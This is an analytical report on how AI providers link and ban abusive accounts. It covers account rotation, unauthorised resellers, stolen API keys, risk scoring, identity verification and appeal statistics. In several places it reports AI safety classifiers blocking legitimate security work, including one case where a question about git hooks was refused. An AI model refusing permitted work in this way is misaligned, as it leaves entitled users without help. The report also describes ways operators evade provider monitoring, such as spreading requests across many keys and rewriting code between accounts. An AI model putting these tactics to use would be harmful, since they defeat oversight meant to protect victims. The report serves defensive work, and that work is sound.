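Security researchers quickly criticised Anthropic's report because it contained no indicators. Threat reports usually list indicators such as domains, file hashes or IP addresses so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. The Stack quoted a researcher known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic had provided none of these and little else that anyone could verify. The Stack contrasted the report with one that Volexity had published a month earlier, which did include indicators. Volexity's report covered UTA0388, one of the groups that overlapped with OpenAI's phishing cluster.

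Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences would probably detect them. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he took the lack of indicators as a sign that Anthropic didn't want to be challenged on this. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but said defenders needed more specifics, such as prompts, code samples and failures.

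Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing only partly answers the complaint. It lets another AI company search for the same operator, and the indicators are probably most useful there. But possible victims outside these agreements still have no indicators to search for, and independent researchers can't check whether the accounts belonged to one group. MITRE's entry on the campaign cites Anthropic's report for almost every technique it lists, so it isn't a second source.

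The operators' use of off-the-shelf tools, which Beaumont pointed out, also limits how much publishing indicators could have helped. Hashes of popular open-source scanners would have matched the files of many legitimate testers. The addresses of the relay network would have been far more useful, at least until the operators replaced them. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 threat report includes indicators.

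### Which accounts to investigate first

Investigating one operation can take a team ten days, so it has to choose its cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe Anthropic's method for ranking cases in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They started from a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions in it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue they used.

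They then gave each account a risk score out of 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the user's intent and skill, their attempts to avoid detection, and any matches with threat intelligence.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the user could automate it.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences.

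Security teams traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them so that one missing factor doesn't reduce the total to zero. Suppose a user clearly intends harm and has built working malware, but nobody has found a victim. With 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the account scores 50, slightly above the study's average of 46.8. Multiplying the scores would give zero, and the account would disappear from the queue. The sum indicates how much attention an account deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

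The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so the rise didn't come from accounts using more techniques.

### Why counting techniques works badly

The number of techniques an account uses is a weak predictor of its risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.27 between the two, which means that differences in the number of techniques account for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was no better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. A model can supply techniques that its user has never learned, and the least skilled users employed about 16 on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

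The kind of technique was more informative. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, too many for this to separate the worst cases from the rest. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between machines inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, almost ten points above the overall average. Stealing stored passwords and installing web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server, were also several times more common among the highest-risk accounts. People do these things after they have broken in, whereas someone can write malware without ever using it.

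Some of this relationship probably comes from how Anthropic built the score. Impact is worth up to 30 points, and an account that is moving through a victim's network has already had an impact. The study therefore supports using lateral movement to quickly find accounts that would score highly on a full review. It provides less evidence that the score measures danger correctly, because nobody compared it with an independent record of the damage.

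Anthropic expects even the kind of technique to become a less useful sign of risk, because more users are adopting techniques from the later stages of an attack. It considers the scaffolding, meaning the code and tools an operator builds around the model, a more durable sign. Its main example is the GTG-1002 campaign, which received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts used. The operators ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and connected it to open-source hacking tools. Claude could then scan a network, choose what to examine next and use the passwords it found, while people made the main decisions.

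This conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on one campaign. ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that directs a whole attack, so the 13,873 actions don't show how common such scaffolding was. GTG-2002 also ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, but an authorised tester might do the same, so an analyst would have to look at what the tools did and to whom.

How accounts rank also depends on whether they have been linked. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as 832 actors, although one actor may hold several accounts. If the freight company's attacker were in the data, the consultant's account would probably rank near the bottom, because it was used only to look at public websites and known flaws. The account used to export the database would rank higher. An analyst would have to link the accounts to see that one operator had worked through most of an intrusion. A provider that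 investigates only its highest-scoring accounts will therefore miss some of the accounts in an operation, unless it uses the high-scoring ones to search for the others and then scores the group again.

### The accounts that nobody caught

All 832 accounts in the study had already been detected. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail to match with ATT&CK. An operator who sends a few ordinary-looking requests through each account is less likely to be detected or to leave that much detail, so the study probably underrepresents the campaigns that are hardest to link.

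This selection also affects the rise from 33% to 56%. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the same operators are active in both halves of the year. The only change is that the provider gets better at catching the riskier ones.

| | Low risk | Medium risk or higher | Share at medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in each half | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half | 200 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 33% |
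| Caught in the second half | 200 (20%) | 255 (51%) | 56% |

Better detection alone could therefore explain the whole increase. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, and the timing fits, because the second half begins around September 2025, when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 and began improving its classifiers. They also point out that users' attempts to discover accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This is consistent with a real shift towards live attacks, but the data come from the same caught accounts, so better detection of live attacks could also explain it.

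Published investigations have a similar bias. GTG-1002 involved thousands of requests and about 30 targets, and Anthropic noticed it within two weeks. The quieter campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months. A campaign won't become a case study if investigators never connect the operator's accounts, and it may appear in the records only as a few minor bans, or not at all. Successful cases therefore show that linkage can work but not how often it does. A provider could get a better estimate by having its staff run mock campaigns across several accounts, without telling investigators which accounts, and counting how many of the campaigns they find.

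## Account rotation, resellers and stolen credentials

The freight company's attacker has three accounts and keeps using them. Other operators open a new account for every task, buy access from an unauthorised reseller or use somebody else's API key. Account rotation splits an operator's activity into many small pieces that the provider has to merge. Resellers and stolen keys also mix the work of unrelated people in one account, and the provider has to separate that work before it links anything.

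### ScopeCreep and the one-conversation account

OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI named the operation ScopeCreep because the developer disguised the malware as a popular crosshair tool for video games. When players downloaded it from a public code repository, the malware stole passwords and login sessions from their browsers and sent an alert about each new victim to a Telegram channel.

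This kind of rotation removes almost everything a provider normally learns from an account's past. Magnet, which records the capabilities each user has collected, would rarely record more than one per user. The email addresses don't repeat, and no account lasts long enough to show anyone's working hours.

The malware was harder to disguise because every conversation was about the same program. If a developer pastes 500 lines of code into a chat, changes 20 and pastes the result into a new account the next day, the two texts still share 96% of their lines. OpenAI doesn't say how much code this developer pasted each time. But when the malware crashed, the developer gave ChatGPT the code and the stack trace, a list of the functions running when the error occurred. OpenAI says this exposed the developer's tools and live command-and-control infrastructure.

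The program also sent encrypted web traffic through port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic, and the developer asked ChatGPT for help with certificate errors in that setup. Another programmer might do the same, but very few would also be debugging a Telegram alert about newly infected computers. An operator could have a model rewrite the code between accounts, as GTG-20006 did to evade antivirus software, but the program would still need to do the same unusual things.

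OpenAI doesn't say which of these clues it used or how many accounts were involved. It credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't describe it. The process may have flagged several conversations separately before anyone connected them, since some requests were suspicious on their own. One asked for code that would exempt a program from Microsoft's antivirus scans, a request that would look suspicious even from a new account. ScopeCreep is therefore good evidence that a provider can catch an operator who rotates accounts, but weaker evidence that it could do so if every request looked like routine IT work.

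OpenAI banned the accounts it had found and worked with the code host to take down the repository. The takedown probably disrupted the developer more than the bans did, because the developer was going to abandon the accounts anyway. Some samples of the malware reached VirusTotal, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

Honest users can also show this pattern when they register. Someone who wants privacy may sign up with a temporary address, ask one question and never return. The sign-up pattern can help a provider decide which accounts to compare, but the provider needs evidence from the conversations before banning an account.

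### When software changes the accounts

The ScopeCreep developer may have opened accounts by hand. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers now automate both account registration and switching between accounts, which lets them get around usage limits and exploit free trials.

The same edition describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's model Gemini to work out how to operate a victim's phone. Its operators can send new Gemini API keys to installed copies, so blocking one key may interrupt the malware only briefly. But part of its prompt is fixed in the program, so a provider could search for that text and find the next key as soon as an infected phone used it. Google disabled the assets associated with the operators but doesn't say whether it searched this way.

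A fixed prompt can help link sessions or accounts even if it shows no sign of harm. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to generate parts of its own code. Google's analysts thought the prompt would be unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A classifier would therefore be unlikely to flag it, but once an analyst has found the prompt in one malicious program, the same wording under another API key is a strong lead.

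Google also linked the HONESTCUE samples to each other without using account records. The samples differed by small successive changes, much like the versions of ScopeCreep, and a single user had submitted them to VirusTotal. Google concluded that one person or a small group had probably written them.

### What a reseller's account contains

Unauthorised resellers serve many people through one account, as companies that build products on a model do, but without the provider's permission. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, they create accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys, and then forward their customers' requests. The provider's records show the reseller's registration, payment and network details, but not those of the person who wrote the request.

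One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how misleading a shared account can be. Investigators found a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had drafted the whole application in about an hour. A detector that treated the account as one user would have combined that customer's work with everyone else's.

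The reverse error is just as easy to make. In this invented example, a reseller has 100 accounts and 1,000 customers, one of whom is the freight company's attacker. Each customer sends six requests, and the reseller assigns each request to an account at random.

The chance that the attacker's six requests all end up in different accounts is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) / 100⁶ ≈ 86%

| What the provider examines together | Freight requests | Other requests | Other people |
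|---|---|---|---|
| An account that received one freight request | Usually 1 | About 60 | About 58 |
| All 100 accounts | 6 | 5,994 | 999 |

If the provider examines each account separately, it will probably never see two parts of the campaign together. If it merges all 100 accounts because they use the same proxies, it will capture the whole campaign but may blame the attacker for what the 999 other people using those accounts did, or blame those people for the attack.

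In practice, investigators can use shared proxies and registration patterns to identify the pool of accounts, then use the freight company's name, a private server or a long instruction file to find one customer's requests within it. Accidental matches are also rarer among the pool's 6,000 requests than across the entire service.

This only works if the provider has the text. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for dozens of life-science researchers sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. But the platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts that lacked this protection. In those sessions they described the researchers as customers and discussed how Claude's safety classifiers affected them. A platform's own engineering work can reveal who its customers are, even when the provider can't read what those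 customers wrote.

### The scale of resale

The largest published case involves model copying rather than hacking. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it links to Alibaba. It says activity peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the attribution as an allegation and includes no reply from Alibaba.

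Anthropic had made an earlier accusation in June, against Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Global Times covered the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. He objects to Anthropic's motives and its view of distillation, but doesn't address how Anthropic connected the accounts.

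Anthropic's figures for four companies also show why a limit on traffic per account would catch some pools and miss others. The last column is based on the assumption that the listed accounts carried all the listed traffic in equal shares.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Traffic | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million exchanges in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
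| Zhipu | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Six requests a day would be light use for one person, and even 860 would be normal for a company whose software calls the model automatically. These operations stand out only after the provider combines the activity from all their accounts.

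Linking accounts together doesn't establish that one organisation sent all their requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed all of the second pool's requests to Alibaba would have been wrong about some of them, even if Anthropic's overall attribution is correct.

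### People who don't know whose model they are using

A reseller's customer may not be the person who wrote the request either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude while letting those customers believe a Chinese model was answering. In one exchange that DeepSeek relayed, an IT operator working with a Russian government agency's data exposed live credentials for a government database. Anthropic's description of the user as an IT operator suggests the user may have had the credentials for work, though an analyst who found them in a fraudulent account would have good reason to suspect an intrusion.

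Criminal services can hide the provider in the same way. Google's February report describes underground services that claim to have independent models but depend on commercial ones. A buyer may therefore not know who the provider is, and the provider knows only the accounts the service uses.

Resellers can harm their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers, which could let strangers use their accounts. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime used transcripts from third-party vendors to train a model.

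Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to look for networks of resold accounts. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation, so it can act against the whole network instead of banning accounts one at a time. It may also require identity checks when it detects signs of resale.

False registrations are reason enough for a provider to close a fraudulent pool, even if it doesn't know who wrote each request. The provider needs much better evidence before it tells the police that a particular customer attacked the freight company. Closing the pool also cuts off people who did nothing malicious, including some who never knew their requests were going to that provider.

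Anthropic's case of a China-based dating-app studio shows that one operator can still be identifiable behind resellers. The studio used resellers to rotate its access to Claude, which ran thousands of fake dating profiles. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the studio over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic still attributed a set of throwaway organisations and accounts held by the studio's employees to the same operation. It also published the address of a proxy that carried the studio's traffic, but it doesn't say which clues it used to make the connection.

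### Stolen keys and the victim's good name

A stolen API key gives the thief access to a real customer's account, perhaps one with years of paid invoices and thousands of harmless requests. A monitor that is less likely to flag established customers would also be less likely to flag the thief. Anthropic notes that criminals can also resell the key, and that the customer is billed for whatever they run on it.

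Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a lawsuit over this kind of theft, which the company filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people over a network it tracks as Storm-2139. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the case involved API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, the network's members collected credentials that customers had exposed in public, altered what the services could do and resold the access. Buyers used it mainly to make sexual images, including of celebrities, and not to hack anyone.

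Different people in the network created, supplied and used the tools. The stolen keys therefore also posed the problem of resale, because many strangers could appear under one victim's name. An email to Microsoft's lawyers accused one proxy of stealing keys and said it had more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft doesn't confirm that number.

A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. Members then speculated online about who the unidentified defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Through the lawsuit, Microsoft obtained evidence about the people involved that request logs alone could hardly have supplied. The lawsuit also led to the lawyers' names, personal details and, in some cases, photographs being posted in the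 network's channels.

By 2026, intruders were using stolen keys for hacking. According to TechAfrica News (2026), Google found that exposed keys and misconfigured tools had created a black market for AI resources, and it disabled accounts in response. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and their suppliers entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist switched among several keys so that the traffic would blend in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had breached at least 14.

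### How a change in use can reveal a thief

The owner's history can also work against the thief, because it gives the provider something to compare new activity with. Suppose a translation company's key normally carries 2,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 200. (The standard deviation measures how much the daily count usually varies.) A simple measure of how unusual a day is would be:

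z = (today's requests − usual requests) / standard deviation

If a thief adds 1,000 requests, z is (3,000 − 2,000) / 200 = 5, which is well outside normal variation. If the thief spreads the same 1,000 requests over ten similar keys, each key receives 100 extra and its z is only 0.5, a difference the provider would see on many ordinary days.

The content of the requests is harder to disguise. A translation company has probably never asked a model to scan a network, so even a few such requests would be new for its account. If requests from all ten keys suddenly start to mention the same political party's website, the provider also has a reason to link those sessions.

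In one of Anthropic's cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, used a stolen key for about three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used it to work on his own online shop for stolen card data. Few customers would have a legitimate reason to combine these tasks. The shop is especially useful for linking accounts because he was already developing it, so its code could match requests he had sent through other accounts.

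Switching keys may leave a trace. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI vendor's test environment, automatically switched from his own keys to the vendor's and continued attacking the same vendor. If an attack stops halfway under one account and resumes moments later under another, the same person is probably using both, even if the accounts' owners are strangers. Anthropic also linked a later campaign against about 30 AI companies to the infrastructure GTG-50020 had used.

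Legitimate customers' activity also changes when they launch products, move to new servers or hire penetration testers. If a service has 100,000 business keys and the activity on each changes this noticeably once every two years, the provider will see about 137 harmless changes a day. The provider can ask a key's registered owner whether the new activity is theirs, but it can't check a rotated account this way because the attacker is the only person to ask.

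### Why a ban hits the wrong customer

If the provider closes the translation company's account, the company's product stops working for its customers, and the thief may have another key ready. Revoking only the stolen key does less damage because the account's other keys still work, but any program that uses the stolen key will fail until the owner replaces the key.

Replacing the key doesn't help for long if the thief still controls the computer that stores it. Anthropic found malware disguised as AI software that watched for new login sessions after the victim's credentials had been reset, and sent those to the attacker too. So the provider has to warn the owner, who must clean the computer before creating a new key. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the affiliates and worked with victims, industry partners and the authorities. It says the stolen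 keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

An investigation can also harm the victim if analysts treat everything in a stolen account as evidence about the thief. A search for the thief's control server may correctly lead to the thief's other accounts, but a search for the payment card on file would lead to the victim's colleagues. Analysts need to establish which sessions are the thief's before they take any indicators from the account.

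| Signal | Account rotation | Unauthorised reseller | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Starts again with each account | Mixes many customers | Belongs to the victim, but a sudden break can reveal the thief |
| Registration and payment | Details change, though the sign-up pattern may recur | Point to the reseller | Point to the victim |
| Source IP address | May recur | Usually points to the reseller's proxies | A new address may reveal the thief |
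| Targets and control servers in requests | Survive | Survive if the provider has the text and can separate customers | Survive and may stand out from the owner's work |
| Code and instruction files | Survive unless the operator rewrites them | Can pick out one customer across a pool | May match the thief's earlier accounts |
| Working hours | Visible only after the provider links accounts | Mix many customers' hours | Mix with the owner's hours |

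## Account bans and the cost of coming back

If the provider links all three of the freight attacker's accounts and closes them while an agent is exporting the database, the agent gets no further instructions from the model, so the export may fail. But the attacker keeps every script the model has already written and every password already stolen, and the freight company stays exposed until someone warns it.

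The attacker may also keep the old conversations. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose consumer accounts the company has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. This is fair to a customer who was banned by mistake and would otherwise lose months of work. If attackers can also export their data, they can paste an unfinished project into a new account and continue, although the provider could try to match the pasted text to the banned account's conversations.

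A ban also alerts the attacker, who can compare the lost accounts with the surviving ones if the provider closes accounts one at a time.

### One at a time or all together

Suppose an operator has 20 accounts and breaks into a new organisation every four days. Investigators have found four of the accounts and expect to find two more each day. In the next table, we assume that harm is proportional to the number of open accounts.

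| What the provider does | How the operator reacts | Expected new victims |
|---|---|---|
| Waits eight days, then bans all 20 accounts | Notices nothing until the end | 2 |
| Bans each account when it finds it | Changes nothing | 0.9 |
| Bans the first four accounts immediately | Replaces whatever linked the accounts, which hides the other 16 for 40 days | 8 |

With these numbers, waiting leads to fewer victims on average if the operator has more than about a 15% chance of reacting. But the advantage disappears if the mapping takes longer than planned. If the provider waited 20 days, the operator would have broken into five organisations while the provider knew about the operation. The provider can limit this harm by warning likely victims immediately.

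Anthropic closed accounts as it found them in the GTG-1002 case. OpenAI dealt with a much larger set of accounts in July 2026, when it stopped a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Investigators then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had fully disrupted this cluster by 28 July. The Tribune doesn't report whether OpenAI left the first accounts open during those three days. Leaving them open would have been less dangerous than during a break-in, since nobody was losing a customer database.

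OpenAI now regularly bans whole networks of accounts for this kind of copying. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts a week and 1% of the links were wrong, it would shut out 200 customers a week who had nothing to do with the network.

### Measures short of a ban

A provider that is unsure about an account, or wants to keep watching it, can restrict it instead.

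| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits how many requests an account can send in a given time | An operator can spread the work over more accounts |
| Restricting tools | Lets the model explain a script but not run it | The operator can run the script elsewhere |
| Revoking a key | Cuts off every program that uses the key | The account may have other keys, and an honest owner's software stops working |
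| Warning the customer | Lets the owner of a stolen key secure their systems | If the attacker registered the account, the warning goes to the attacker |

Linking accounts matters even for measures milder than a ban, such as throttling. With a limit of 50 requests a day per account, a campaign of 6,000 requests would take 120 days on one account but only two days on 60. To slow the operator down, the limit has to apply to the 60 accounts together.

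### The price of a new identity

An operator who loses an account needs a new email address and perhaps a phone number, a payment card or a stolen key. If each replacement identity costs c and lasts for L useful requests, a campaign of N requests needs about N/L identities, so:

cost in identities ≈ c × N / L

Suppose a campaign needs 6,000 requests, and each identity costs $5 and lasts 100 requests before the provider bans it. These figures are illustrative.

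| | Cost of one identity (c) | Requests per identity (L) | Identities needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 100 | 60 | $300 |
| Faster linkage | $5 | 10 | 600 | $3,000 |
| Stricter registration | $50 | 100 | 60 | $3,000 |
| Both | $50 | 10 | 600 | $30,000 |

The two improvements multiply, so making each one ten times better raises the total a hundredfold. An operator registering 600 accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would also spend 100 hours, though software can do much of this work.

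Banning a linked cluster lowers L by closing accounts the operator has barely used, which banning single accounts can't do. Suppose the operator prepares all 60 accounts in advance and the provider closes them together after 2,000 requests in total. Each account has then sent only 33 requests on average. If this keeps happening, the campaign will need 180 accounts and cost $900 instead of $300.

Operators may also keep L low themselves to avoid detection. The ScopeCreep developer used each account for a single conversation. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the 4,000 users averaged fewer than four suspicious requests each over the two busiest days. At $5 an account, that would be at least $1.25 per request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says the attempts were not necessarily successful, so the price of a useful request was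 probably higher. The average covers only two days, so it doesn't show how long the accounts lasted.

Stricter registration may raise c less than a provider hopes, because an operator can choose the cheapest way to get access. If an identity check makes registering an account cost $50 but a reseller offers equivalent access for $8, c rises only to $8. Unless the reseller uses stolen keys, it has to get past the same check, so its price should rise too.

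A lone criminal who expects to make $10,000 from the freight company's records would not spend $30,000 on accounts, but a state group might. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese programme called "cyber special operations", which mainly runs influence and intimidation campaigns despite its name. It appears to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If such a programme employed 300 people at $20,000 a year each, $30,000 would be 0.5% of its annual wage bill.

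The quality of the alternatives probably limits a group like this, since it has no reason to keep paying for accounts once it can run a good enough model itself. The Chinese programme already used locally deployed models. One of its members asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

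### Operators who came back

The published evidence of operators returning after a ban comes mostly from influence operations and fraud.

| Operator | Type of activity | What happened after the first ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", from Russia | Influence operation | Returned to ChatGPT with new accounts, which OpenAI also banned |
| The actor behind "A2Z" | Influence operation | OpenAI connected it to a later operation that Anthropic disrupted |
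| Large scam centres | Fraud | Very often try to restart with some changes, according to OpenAI |
| Accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba | Copying a model | The traffic moved to a second pool of accounts |
| The three malware and phishing clusters in OpenAI's October 2025 report | Cyber | OpenAI reports no return |

Stop News came back less than a year after OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024. It was easy to recognise because it posted to websites posing as the same news outlets as before, but it now used ChatGPT to make far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. In the A2Z case, OpenAI made the connection only after Anthropic had published a detailed report. Without that report, OpenAI might have believed that its ban had ended the operation.

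The lack of a cyber case is only weak evidence that bans work better against hackers. An influence operation has to publish its work, so outsiders can see when it resumes. Someone who writes malware can return quietly, and the provider may record a new cluster without realising that it has banned the same person before. Others may move to another company's model. Before OpenAI banned the phishing cluster, its operators were already researching what they could automate with DeepSeek.

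### Checking who the customer is

Providers can raise c most directly by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an individual must show a physical government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy or digital ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide a legal name, address and business registration number. So far, Anthropic asks for this only in certain situations, such as during routine checks or when a customer wants particular capabilities.

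OpenAI has a similar check for organisations that want its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research company Forrester suggested that one purpose was to tie each developer to a single organisation. Such a limit matters because a banned person could otherwise return by using the same passport to verify new accounts. To prevent this, the provider has to recognise a document it has seen before. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it compares new applicants with people it has banned.

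The strictest checks apply to cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so users who pass stronger verification should get more capable tools. In April, the company gave its most thoroughly vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that the newer GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised offensive work.

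Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Kind of work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
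| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some requirements take time as well as money to meet. A small testing firm that lacks an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with recognised certifications, and a client reference or similar evidence from the past 12 months. An operator could try to buy an old company and fake the rest, but would have to do this again after every ban. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

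A vetted account is also a better target for thieves, so both companies have tightened their sign-in rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber have had to sign in with a passkey held on a physical device or drop back to standard access. Anthropic required customers with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Someone who steals such a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, this tier no longer allows API keys.

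These programmes add little to the freight campaign's costs, because most of its requests don't need a vetted account. Vetting mainly affects operators who need help with work that classifiers block, such as writing a new exploit.

### What honest researchers pay

Vetting also delays legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith security work in the past. A penetration tester who wins a one-week contract may finish it before Anthropic decides whether to grant Red Team Access. Individuals can't apply for this tier. A freelancer with a registered firm might qualify if the firm is credited with discovering a publicly catalogued flaw, or has similar proof. Otherwise the firm needs two certified testers, which rules out a one-person business.

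Anthropic also requires separate approval for work on a client's systems. It generally requires participants to let it retain their data, which may be hard to reconcile with a client's demand for confidentiality. An earlier version of the same page, from October 2026, lists reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation away, including the legal environment the organisation operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore refuse access to some applicants whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

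Better account security also makes accounts harder to recover. OpenAI warns that its support staff can't reset a password or use standard email recovery while the stricter sign-in protection is on. A researcher who loses both the device and the recovery keys may lose the account.

Anthropic says that even after approval, members may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work. Non-members can also trigger the same classifiers by accident. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude Code blocking a question about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code.

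The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers complain about the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This is a serious objection to raising c too far, because past a certain point stricter checks push attackers towards models that no provider monitors, while honest customers still have to go through the checks.

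### Wrongful bans

Customers who think Anthropic banned them by mistake can log in with the banned account and file an appeal. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals, most recently in the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). The next table compares the July totals with figures from the page's January edition and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
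|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

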